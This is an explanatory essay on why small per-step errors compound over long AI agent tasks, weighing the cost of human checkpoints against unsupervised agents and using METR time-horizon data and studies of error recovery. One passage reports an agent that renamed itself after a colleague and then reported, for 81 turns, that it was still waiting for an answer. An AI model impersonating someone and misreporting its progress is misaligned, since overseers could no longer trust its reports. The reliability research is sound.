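# Compounding errors in AI agents and the economics of human checkpoints

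## Why autonomous agents are expected to win, and the reply from compounding errors

An AI agent is a computer program that takes actions toward a goal, such as editing files, running other programs, sending messages and placing orders. Most current agents run on a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text. A company that uses an agent has to decide how much of its work a person checks before the work takes effect. Many people who write about AI expect competition to favor agents that work without these checks, because human reviewers are slow and have to be paid. One reply is that an agent that gets nearly every step right can still fail at a long task, because small chances of error add up over many steps. If a failed task costs enough, paying someone to check the work is cheaper.

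### Tools, supervised agents and unsupervised agents

Suppose a web shop wants to replace its billing system. A skilled engineer would need 40 hours to read the old code, move the customer records into a new database, rewrite the programs that use them, test everything and switch to the new system. The job's *task length* is 40 hours, the time a skilled person needs, regardless of how long the AI system runs.

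The engineer could use AI as a *tool*, a system whose output a person decides whether to act on. She asks for a piece of code, reads it, and pastes it in or throws it away. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern traces this use of the word to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who apparently introduced it in 2011. For Karnofsky, tools and agents both start by working out which action scores best. A tool then shows that action to the user, while an agent carries it out. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which shows a route and leaves the driving to the user.

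An *unsupervised agent* acts throughout a task, with no human check before the end. For example, an agent asked to move a shop to a new billing system would complete the switch before anyone checked its work.

A *supervised agent* takes the same kinds of action but stops for human review at set points, or before set kinds of action such as changing live customer records. At each stop, or *checkpoint*, the engineer checks the work so far. If it is wrong, the agent returns to the last good state and redoes the work. The *checkpoint interval* is the amount of work between two checkpoints, measured in human-hours. With an 8-hour interval, the billing job has four checkpoints before delivery. That is far fewer reviews than approving every edit would require, and the distinction matters to much of the disagreement below.

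### The economic case for removing the person

Gwern gives two reasons why agents will displace tools. He spends most of his essay arguing that systems learn better when they can choose their own data, experiments and computations. His simpler, economic reason is that taking the person out of the loop makes a process faster and cheaper.

The argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. As engineers speed up one part of a process, the slowest remaining part takes up more of the total time, and further speed-ups achieve less. If a part takes 10% of the time, removing it raises output by only about 11% (Gwern rounds this to 10%). He gives a starker example of a trading algorithm whose human overseer accounts for half the time each decision takes. However much the algorithm improves, the firm can never trade more than twice as fast as it does now.

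The same thing happens to the billing job. Suppose the agent needs 4 hours of running time and the engineer spends 1 hour at each of the four checkpoints, so the job takes 8 hours. If a new model works ten times as fast, the agent's share falls to 24 minutes, but the job still takes nearly four and a half hours because the engineer's share is unchanged. Removing her would have made the job twice as fast with the old model, but would make it eleven times as fast with the new one. The gain from removing the person therefore grows as the AI improves, and Gwern adds that it may justify replacing her with an AI that is worse in many other respects, provided it is better on something like cost or speed.

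His most instructive evidence comes from "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players let the program do most of the playing and picked among the moves it suggested. From around 2007, Gwern writes, wins increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick. Human checking had begun to do more harm than good, but in a game with fixed rules, where the program had become better than the person at every move. We would need evidence from software work to know whether an engineer reviewing a billing system is in the same position.

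Speed also matters less in most work than in trading. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that few jobs require fast reactions or long sequential calculations. For those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, it says engineers build a narrow automatic system for the fast part and leave people in charge of the whole. A shop can usually wait four hours for its billing system. But the hours of the engineer who reviews the agents' work are still limited. At 4 hours of review per job, she can get through ten jobs in a 40-hour week, whether the agents take a day or a minute for each. Gwern describes a similar constraint in the US Air Force, which had great difficulty hiring and keeping enough pilots to oversee its drones.

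He concludes that people will systematically prefer agents to tools "unless they're considerably worse", so his prediction depends on how good agents are. He also argues, more abstractly, that an agent can always match a tool because it can decline to act and merely give advice, but this requires the agent to have learned when acting is a bad idea. He concedes that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worry about many systems failing at once may all slow adoption, though he thinks the pressure to adopt agents will always be there.

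### The reply in four premises

According to the reply, on long tasks unchecked agents *are* considerably worse, by enough to outweigh the engineer's salary. The argument needs four premises.

1. A long task needs most of its steps to be right. (A *step* is one action or decision that can be right or wrong.)
2. Agents do not reliably catch their own errors.
3. An error found late costs more than the check that would have found it early.
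4. Better models will not soon change this.

Suppose early in the billing job the agent treats the old price column as dollars when it holds cents. Nothing crashes. The agent moves the records, rewrites the programs around them and writes tests, which pass because they contain the same mistake. This is a *silent error*, one that gives no sign until someone or something checks the work. At the first checkpoint, the engineer sees a $49 subscription listed at $4,900, and the agent redoes at most 8 hours of work. Without a checkpoint, the shop may well learn of the error from its customers.

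A developer writing for the technology publisher O'Reilly encountered compounding errors on a small scale in a simulated card game. In early runs, only 37% of the hands passed. If the language model miscounted the player's total on the third card, every later decision in that hand used the wrong number, and the hand was worthless even if the rest of the logic was correct. This is one person's anecdote about one program, but it illustrates the mechanism. In business use, the damage can spread further because agents act quickly and across many systems at once, as the Social Science Research Council notes in presenting a primer on agent oversight.

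Much of the argument depends on whether agents catch their own errors. If the agent noticed the mistake with the cents by itself, it would lose only a few minutes to an early slip, and the length of the job would matter far less. Gwern counts compounding errors as a weakness of *tools*. A system trained only on records of what people did has never met the situations that its own mistakes lead to. It does badly in them, which leads it further astray, and its shortfall grows with the square of the time elapsed. In the board game Go, for instance, some strategies are so poor that no human player uses them, so a program trained on human games doesn't learn how to answer them. A program that learns by playing encounters those positions and learns to recover from them. On this view, errors compound because the system learned by imitation, and training by trial and error fixes the problem.

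That is a serious objection to the second premise, and probably to the fourth, but it depends on mistakes showing up during training. A lost game of Go shows up at once, while a billing system that overcharges one class of customer at the end of the quarter is much harder to build into a training exercise.

The premise about late errors can also fail. When an agent finishes the job in 24 minutes, the shop loses little time by throwing away a bad attempt and running another, but someone has to know that the attempt was bad. The shop does not need the engineer for that purpose if an *automatic check* (a test, a proof checker, a vote among several attempts, a second model) can detect bad attempts, but the saving disappears if only she can. A second run also cannot undo a failure that has already reached customers.

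As for the last premise, researchers track progress by an agent's *time horizon*, the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, such as 50% or 80%. If the time horizon at a high enough success rate soon passes 40 hours, the reply will have been correct about the billing job for only a few years.

### Who argues for it, and who against

Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to defending the whole reply. They describe a "capability-reliability gap" between what AI can do in a demonstration and what it can do dependably, and they call it a major barrier to useful agents. They and others later proposed, in a paper noted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy because reliability lags behind. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business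 sense." They expect market forces, with some help from regulation, to keep people in control.

They cite self-driving cars as evidence. Waymo, which has the strongest safety record of the four companies they compare, leads the market. Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They think the link between safety and success is causal, which is plausible for cars. But the sample is only four companies, and a regulator can take a careless car company off the road, which nobody can do to a shop with a sloppy billing system.

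The Knight First Amendment Institute essay agrees with Gwern on one point: if a person must approve every action, either the person becomes a rubber stamp or a less safe competitor wins. The essay instead defends sparser control: audits, monitoring, automatic cut-outs, limits on what a system can touch, and designs that let people reverse its actions. Its objection applies to approving each edit, but doesn't seem to apply to a review after every 8 hours of work.

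Their view also doesn't depend on AI staying weak. In September 2025, they explained in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they expect AI to affect society slowly even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, because organisations and laws change slowly. They can therefore give up much of the fourth premise, read as a forecast about technology, and keep most of their view. The version of the reply that rests on compounding errors alone cannot give up as much and still hold.

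Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, offers more limited support. Computer Weekly's *DeepMind founder warns of compounding AI agent errors* reports that he told an audience in early 2025 that a 1% error rate over a plan of 5,000 steps "compounds like compound interest", until it is a matter of chance whether the answer is right. This supports the first premise. But Hassabis was talking about planning ahead with an imperfect model of the world, and an agent that sees the result of each action has chances to correct its errors along the way. His proposed remedy was AI that understands the world better, not human checkpoints.

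The fourth premise comes mostly from Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he described a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time is the first nine, and each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes about the same amount of work. He estimated that his team got through two or three nines in five years at Tesla. He thought production software is similar to driving in this way, since one mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people. Patel objected that language models come with much of the general understanding that car developers had to build from scratch, and Karpathy only partly agreed. VentureBeat has since applied the march of nines to multi-step business software, where each step adds to the total chance of failure.

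Karpathy then changed his mind about much of this. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* reports his view that coding agents crossed a "threshold of coherence" in December 2025. In February 2026, he wrote that such agents basically did not work before that December and "basically work since", even on large and long tasks (reproduced in Willison 2026). This is compatible with the march of nines, since an agent can basically work and still be several nines less reliable than a bank would accept. But he had guessed that it would take a decade to make agents work as one would want an employee to, and about four months later he was describing a disruptive change in his own trade. That should lower confidence in the fourth premise, at least for software.

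Others take firmer positions. *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a primer from the research institute Data & Society, holds that AI agents will *always* need human oversight because failure is an ordinary part of how they work. This is a much stronger claim than the cost argument, since failure can be ordinary and still cost less to tolerate than to prevent. On the other side, a critic of Narayanan and Kapoor concedes in *AI is not normal technology* that they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But the critic thinks the question to ask is whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any other technology in history, and answers yes.

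### A claim about cost, not safety

The reply concerns what a company saves by checking, and a company counts only the costs it bears itself. The reply therefore does not show that supervised AI is safe, and none of the four premises is about safety either. Narayanan and Kapoor list industries, including meatpacking, steamboats and mining, in which firms competed by cutting safety because workers or customers bore the harm. If the new billing system leaks card numbers and the shop never has to pay for it, the shop saves nothing by catching the leak at a checkpoint.

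A human check can be worth its cost and still let a dangerous error through. Gwern warns that having a person check each result is "no guarantee of safety", because the AI's own summary may leave out the drawback that matters and because people check less as they come to trust a system, though how much less has to be measured. A reviewer's *miss rate* is the share of faulty work she accepts. An engineer who misses one bad change in five may be well worth her salary on billing systems, but the same miss rate would be alarming if one of those changes could shut down a hospital.

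## How small errors add up over a long task

The premise that a long task needs most of its steps to be right has a simple mathematical form. Suppose the agent moving the web shop to its new billing system gets each step right with probability *p*. Suppose also that success at one step has no effect on the next, and that a single wrong step ruins the job. The agent then gets two steps right with probability *p* × *p*, and all *n* steps right with probability

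success = pⁿ

An agent with a 99% chance of success at each step completes a 100-step job successfully 37% of the time, even though it would look almost perfect to someone watching one step at a time.

To find the longest job that meets a target success rate *q*, set pⁿ equal to *q* and take logarithms of both sides:

n = ln(q) / ln(p)

For a 50% chance of success at 99% accuracy per step, the number of steps is −0.693 divided by −0.01005, or about 69. At 99.9% accuracy per step, it is about 693. The table gives the results for four levels of accuracy.

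| Accuracy per step | Success over 100 steps | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 steps | 2 steps | under 1 step |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps | 22 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps | 223 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps | 100 steps |

When errors are rare, ln(*p*) is almost exactly minus the error rate, so the 50% horizon is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Each nine in Karpathy's "march of nines" cuts the error rate tenfold, which on this formula makes the horizon about ten times as long.

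*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the formula as good news for AI. When a model improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy on single steps, the gain of less than one percentage point can look like the end of progress, but the model can now do jobs ten times as long at the same success rate. The last column of the table is less encouraging. A business that can tolerate only one failed job in a hundred could give just 10 unchecked steps to an agent that is right on 99.9% of steps.

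The formula can account for some self-correction if *p* is read as the chance that a step leaves no lasting error. An agent that repairs nine in ten of its errors before they do any harm has the same horizon as one that makes a tenth as many errors and repairs none. In Hassabis's example of a 1% error rate over 5,000 steps, the chance of success would be less than one in a billion billion if the agent could repair none of its errors. An agent that finishes plans of that length must therefore be repairing errors or making far fewer of them.

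### From steps to half-lives

Steps are an awkward unit because one researcher may count every command an agent types, while another counts only the main stages of the job. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) instead measured tasks by how long they take a human. Using data from METR, a research organisation that gives agents software and research tasks of many lengths, he asked whether an agent's *hazard rate* might stay the same throughout a task. The hazard rate is the chance of a fatal error in the next unit of work if there has been none so far.

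If the hazard rate is constant, an agent's chance of success falls with task length along the same curve as radioactive decay. The agent's *half-life* is the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. An agent with half-life *h* succeeds at a task of length *t* with probability 2^(−t/h), so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. An agent with a half-life of 16 hours would complete the 40-hour billing job about 18% of the time.

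The half-life also determines the horizon at every other success rate. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. METR had estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model it had tested at the time. The ratio of those estimates is 0.25, while the half-life model predicts 0.32. Ord judged the difference to be within the margin of error.

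His curve fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two. He took this as indirect evidence that the tasks are chains of subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents then were not very good at recovering from mistakes. People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies 6% on 12-hour tasks, but their actual success rate on those was above 20%. People may be better at repairing their errors, or the figures may combine skilled and less skilled people, with the skilled ones accounting for most of the successes on long tasks.

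Some long tasks are not chains of dependent steps. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* includes a test in which models answer questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% correctly for videos of under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes, a small drop given how much longer the videos were. METR suspects that a longer video does not add steps, since the answer still depends on a few moments. Finding one clause in a long contract may be similar. Moving a billing system is much closer to a chain, because the new programs depend on the new database and the tests depend on both.

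### Curves in which the hazard falls

To test for a constant hazard, one can fit a curve that allows the hazard to change. The usual choice is the Weibull distribution, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts. It adds a second number, the *shape*, written *k*:

success = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If *k* is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is Ord's. If *k* is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a part that wears out. If *k* is below 1, the hazard falls, so the longer an agent has gone without a fatal error, the less likely it is to make one in the next minute.

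Gus Hamilton fitted this curve to METR's data in early 2026. The shape parameter was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* on 4 February 2026 and gave up his earlier hypothesis. He noted that a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits better, but he was convinced because the shape was significantly below 1 for every model. The shape had also changed little as models improved over the years. Newer models had a lower hazard throughout the task, but their hazard did not fall any faster.

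For a given 50% horizon, a lower shape parameter raises an agent's chance of success on very long tasks. On a task ten times as long as the horizon, the chance of success is 0.1% with a constant hazard, 6% with a shape of 0.6, and 20% with the human shape of 0.37. But a lower shape also makes the agent less dependable on tasks well below the horizon, because more of the failures come early.

METR uses a log-logistic curve, in which each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by a fixed factor. On its software and research tasks, the slope averages about 0.6, so each doubling multiplies those odds by about 1.8. Hamilton found that the log-logistic curve fits slightly better than a Weibull curve.

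The choice of curve matters little near 50% success and a great deal at high success rates. The table applies each curve to an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the length of the longest tasks in METR's original suite. The figures are calculated from the formulas, not measured.

| Curve | 99% horizon | 90% horizon | 80% horizon | Success on a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (constant hazard) | 14 minutes | 2 h 26 min | 5 h 9 min | 18% |
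| Log-logistic, slope 0.6 per doubling | 5 minutes | 1 h 16 min | 3 h 14 min | 31% |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | under 1 minute | 42 minutes | 2 h 25 min | 30% |

So an agent that succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two days might be 99% reliable on tasks of a quarter of an hour, or of less than a minute, depending on the curve. The ranking of the curves is also unsettled, because Hamilton's Weibull shape parameters for the strongest models ranged from 0.6 to 0.9, and a shape of 0.9 would give the Weibull a 99% horizon of nearly 9 minutes, longer than the log-logistic's. Ord considers the Weibull slightly more plausible before taking the data into account, but he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain" and notes that much useful work needs that level of reliability.

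For the billing job, the newer curves weaken the compounding argument somewhat. They give the unsupervised agent about a 30% chance of success, compared with 18% under a constant hazard, but the shop would still lose more than two jobs in three. On short stretches of work, the newer curves mostly predict lower success than simple compounding does, so cutting a long job into small unchecked pieces is a less promising way to avoid checks.

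### What a mix of tasks can hide

METR tests agents on many different tasks, not on the first ten hours of one task and then the whole of it. A hazard that seems to fall may therefore reflect differences between the tasks rather than how an agent behaves as it works.

Suppose half of the shop's jobs are awkward, with a half-life of 1 hour, and half are routine, with a half-life of 16 hours. Within each job the hazard is constant. The agent then succeeds at 58% of 2-hour jobs, 45% of 4-hour jobs and 36% of 8-hour jobs. If all the jobs had the same constant hazard, 58% at 2 hours would mean 34% at 4 hours and 12% at 8. The agent nearly always fails at long awkward jobs, so almost all of its successes at 8 hours are routine ones, and the success rate on those falls slowly. Someone who fitted a single curve to all the jobs would wrongly conclude that the agent becomes less likely to fail as it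 works.

Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, a log-logistic curve could come entirely from tasks with constant but different hazards, or from tasks in which the hazard *rises* as the agent works. METR's average slope puts the 80% horizon at about a fifth of the 50% horizon, so neither explanation can be ruled out from the curves alone.

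If the hazard is constant within a task, an agent is as likely to succeed at the task twice in a row as it is to succeed once at a task of the same kind that is twice as long. This is true of both difficult and routine tasks, so it is also true of any mixture of them, provided the mixture is the same at every length. One can therefore test whether the hazard is constant by comparing how often an agent succeeds on both of two runs of the same 4-hour task with how often it succeeds on a single run of an 8-hour task.

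In METR's data, agents repeat their successes more often than a constant hazard predicts. If an agent has to succeed four times out of four, its 50% horizon should shrink by a factor of 4 under a constant hazard. An analysis by Merlet Echavarría, cited by Zhao, found that it shrank by a factor of only about 2.4 on average across models. Zhao's own analysis of the five frontier models in METR's earlier release suggests that the hazard is neither constant nor falling, but it relies on assumptions that can't be checked against the data. In the later release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

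This could mean that the hazard really rises within a task, or that the time a task takes a human is an imprecise measure of its difficulty, so that an agent can nearly always do some tasks of a given length and almost never do others. Zhao doesn't choose between these explanations, because only experiments that run the same task at several lengths could settle the question. The second seems at least as natural. Zhao also cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that, for 83% of the agent-task combinations in METR's data, the runs all succeeded or all failed. They would have expected about 60% if the runs were independent.

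Rerunning an agent after it fails helps more if its attempts are independent. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts will include at least one success 97% of the time. If the agent always succeeds at half the jobs and always fails at the other half, five attempts are no better than one. The agents METR tested are somewhere between these extremes, so retrying would help less than simple compounding suggests.

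### Whether errors breed further errors

Independence also implies that making a mistake doesn't change an agent's chance of getting the next step right. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task so simple that neither planning nor knowledge could be the problem. They gave language models a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each step, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 steps without an error.

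Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on. The researchers scored each turn by whether the model had correctly updated its own previous total, so the drop came from the models making new mistakes more often, not from old mistakes being counted again.

This could have happened because the conversation was getting long or because it was filling up with wrong answers. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's history. With an entirely correct history, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. With more wrong answers in the history, accuracy at turn 100 fell, including for larger models. The researchers call this effect *self-conditioning*. They suggest that it happens because a language model learns to produce a likely continuation of its text, and a record full of errors is likely to continue with more errors.

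Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, did not show the effect. At turn 100, the accuracy of Qwen3 models in reasoning mode stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible cause is that reinforcement learning had trained them to get answers right rather than to continue a text, which would fit Gwern's argument that training by trial and error cures compounding. Another is that their input no longer includes their earlier working, so each turn starts fresh. Asking non-reasoning models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

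That removes one way in which errors multiply, but it doesn't mean the model recovers from earlier errors. A model that adds correctly to a wrong total still gets a wrong total. Similarly, a billing agent that has confused cents with dollars will still get the wrong amount even if its later arithmetic is correct.

Reasoning also made individual steps much more reliable. When the researchers asked for many steps in a single turn and required the right total at least 80% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If every step was equally hard, this implies about one error in 1,900 steps for Claude 4 Sonnet and one in 9,750 for GPT-5 (calculated from the compounding formula). Both models would score nearly 100% on a short test, although GPT-5 could complete five times as many steps. Sinha and colleagues caution that doing well at this task is necessary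 but not sufficient for long real-world work. Real tasks offer many possible actions and sometimes several correct plans. However, the researchers also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including web shopping.

If old errors cause new ones, hiding the history from the agent might help. It did help the models without reasoning in the adding task, where the agent needs only the total from the past. But it did harm in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026), a study by an engineer at Microsoft. The study ran nine models, most of them small or several generations old, on artificial tasks such as keeping account balances up to date. Success fell more steeply with task length when the models kept only the current state and a short stretch of history than when they kept the full record.

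An agent's record of its work can mislead it, but may also be the only place where a mistake shows up. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the winning strategy for a puzzle with checkers pieces and had them work out each move from the current position alone. This usually made long runs more stable, since earlier working could no longer mislead the model, but it also made wrong moves permanent. When the model instead worked out the next eight moves before settling on one, it could run into a contradiction and choose a different move. With this lookahead, OpenAI's o4-mini solved puzzles with 13 pieces on each side, whereas the version without it had failed beyond 11.

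### Gradual decline or sudden collapse

Under a constant hazard, success drops fastest at the beginning, from 100% to 50% over the first half-life and then from 50% to 25% over the next. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern, in which small extensions to a task did fairly little harm and then success dropped sharply. They lengthened tasks in a controlled way, by adding steps that an agent could not skip or by joining several tasks into one, and collected more than 3,100 runs with versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4. The tasks involved websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Agents on websites broke down after very small extensions, while those working with operating systems and databases lasted longer.

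The risk of failure at each step seems to rise with task length. But the longer versions also contain more subgoals and decisions, so an agent has more to keep track of at each step. The collapse may be partly because the steps are harder, not only because there are more of them.

Mittal reports that compounding at a constant rate best described the results in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, and a sudden collapse best described the rest. The task closest to real agent work did not fit the constant-rate pattern well. In that task, the agent followed a chain of links, each counting as one step and visible only after the agent had inspected the one before. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of runs at 8 steps. A constant failure rate per step would give 76% at 16 steps, but the actual figure was 13%. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 67% to 27%, where a constant rate would give 45%. Across the long runs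 in the study, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last.

The study's models are old, and its projections don't match its reported accuracy. It gives an average accuracy of 61% per step and projects from this a success rate of 42% at 8 steps, but 0.61 to the power of 8 is about 2%. The projections for longer tasks have the same fault, and the figure of 24% for jobs of 100 steps is not evidence about agents in use. The projections may average over models and tasks with very different error rates, which would make success appear to decline more slowly. The direct measurements are still useful evidence about those older models.

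A much larger experiment had more mixed results. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten openly available models on 396 tasks, for a total of 23,392 runs. The average success rate was 76% on tasks that take people up to 5 minutes, 60% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes and 51% on tasks of 30 to 120 minutes. It was 52% on tasks of two hours or more, so average success did not fall further.

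Khanal and colleagues conclude that reliability falls faster than constant compounding predicts, but this depends on how they measure task length. Their main example is Qwen3 30B, which succeeded at 76% of the shortest tasks and 22% of tasks of 30 to 120 minutes. They treat the longer tasks as four times as long as the short ones, which gives a prediction of 33%. In human time, though, a task of 30 minutes or more is at least six times as long as one of 5 minutes or less. A constant failure rate per human minute would therefore predict at most 19%, slightly below the model's actual result. The difference is far larger for the strongest models. DeepSeek V3 succeeded at 93% of the shortest tasks and 80% of those over two hours, where a constant failure rate would predict at most 17%.

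Agents can therefore do better or worse than simple compounding predicts, depending on whether task length is measured in human time or tool calls. In this experiment, document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes could need as few as 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks of the same human length needed 15 to 25. With partial credit for unfinished work, the average score on software tasks fell from 0.90 at the shortest lengths to 0.44 at the longest, while the average on document tasks only fell from 0.74 to 0.71. For an agent working on a billing system, the software figures are probably the better guide, and the number of dependent steps will probably predict performance better than hours.

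Khanal and colleagues also found that a larger share of runs on longer tasks ended before the agent completed the first subtask. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. They take this as a sign that one error leads to another. It could also mean that the longer tasks were harder from the start, since an agent that fails at the first subtask has had little time to accumulate errors.

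### Noticing a mistake

The reply assumes that agents do not reliably catch their own errors, and records of failed runs include examples of errors they missed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that was supposed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent changed its own account name to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for an answer.

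In one study, Claude, an AI model, read 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In the median run, the error that led to the failure entered 18% of the way through, and the visible failure came much later. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on the contradiction. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of all runs, but no response removed the error.

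These figures do not show how often agents recover, because the sample excludes runs in which an agent caught its mistake and went on to succeed. The early timing is also partly a matter of definition, since Claude recorded the *earliest* fault that contributed to the failure. The judgements came from a language model, and in 37 of the 88 runs with human labels it placed the origin earlier than the step that people had marked as decisive. The study does show that agents could have avoided many of the failures with information they already had. *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu's 2026 survey of 1,547 papers, reports a related finding, that self-correction does not reliably improve reasoning unless the model gets outside feedback.

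Wang and colleagues also judged that restoring the agent's own state from just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. An engineer who sends the billing agent back to Monday's files at a checkpoint would therefore also have to tell it that the old prices are in cents.

### Why average accuracy is a poor guide

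All of this evidence counts against the assumption that errors are independent, but it does not show that pⁿ is consistently too high or too low. When errors cluster, the success rate can be much higher or much lower than pⁿ for the same average accuracy.

Suppose an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong on average, and a single error makes a job fail. If the errors are independent, 37% of its 100-step jobs succeed. If instead the agent makes no errors in nine jobs out of ten, but misunderstands the tenth and gets 10% of its steps wrong, the average error rate is still 1% but 90% of jobs succeed. Errors cluster like this when some jobs are harder than others, or when an agent's earlier errors make later ones more likely (self-conditioning).

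Errors can also cluster at particular steps. In the checkers puzzle, Pushkin and Abbé found that most moves caused almost no errors, while o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few "hard steps" wrong more than half the time on the larger boards. The hard steps differed between models. With 13 pieces on each side, the puzzle takes 195 moves. If a model got one of those moves wrong 90% of the time and never failed at any other, its average accuracy would be 99.5%. The compounding formula would then predict success in 41% of attempts, but the model would succeed in only 10%. Repeating the hard move and taking a majority vote would lower the success rate further, because the wrong answer would usually win.

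The formula pⁿ is still a useful baseline. It shows why tiny differences in accuracy matter so much on long jobs, and it is roughly right when steps are similar and errors don't cluster. But a shop can't learn how often an agent will ruin its billing system from the agent's accuracy on single steps. It would have to give the agent whole jobs, several times each, and count the failures.

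## How reliable agents are on long tasks today

METR gives agents whole tasks and counts how many they fail. Its suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The time horizons it publishes are probably the most quoted figures on how much work an agent can do alone.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first works out how long each task takes a person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that limits the effect of one very slow person. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

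An agent then attempts each task six times. A program scores the attempts, and people review the ones that look like cheating. Finally, METR fits its log-logistic curve to the results and reads off the task lengths at which the predicted success rate is 50% and 80%.

An agent is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. The shop's billing job is also long in this sense.

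METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. If one task in a hundred is impossible because of a bug, even a perfect agent scores only 99%. So the best measurements cover only reliability levels well below what a business might want before it lets an agent handle its customers' money.

### The horizons so far

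In January 2026, METR expanded its test suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. In March, it corrected a mistake in its regularization, a setting that limits how extreme a fitted curve can be. The correction lowered Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from about 14.5 hours to 12.

The first three rows of the table predate the correction. The others come from METR's data file as of 6 October 2026, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reproduces. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

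| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 1.0 h (0.5–1.8) | 15 min (original suite) |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 2.0 h (1.2–3.4) | – |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 3.6 h (2.0–8.0) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 4.9 h (2.7–10.4) | 49 min (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 5.9 h (3.3–13.6) | 66 min (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 12.0 h (5.3–60.6) | 70 min (27–170) |
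| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | 6.4 h (3.9–11.6) | 90 min (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 5.7 h (3.1–12.8) | 54 min (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Apr 2026 | 17.4 h (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 h (1.6–6.7) |

The 50% and 80% columns can rank models differently. Claude Opus 4.6 has twice the 50% horizon of GPT-5.2 but almost the same 80% horizon. Gemini 3.1 Pro has about half the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 but a longer 80% horizon. The intervals overlap so much that these rankings could easily be wrong. Still, a doubling of an agent's 50% horizon may make very little difference to a business that needs four jobs in five to succeed.

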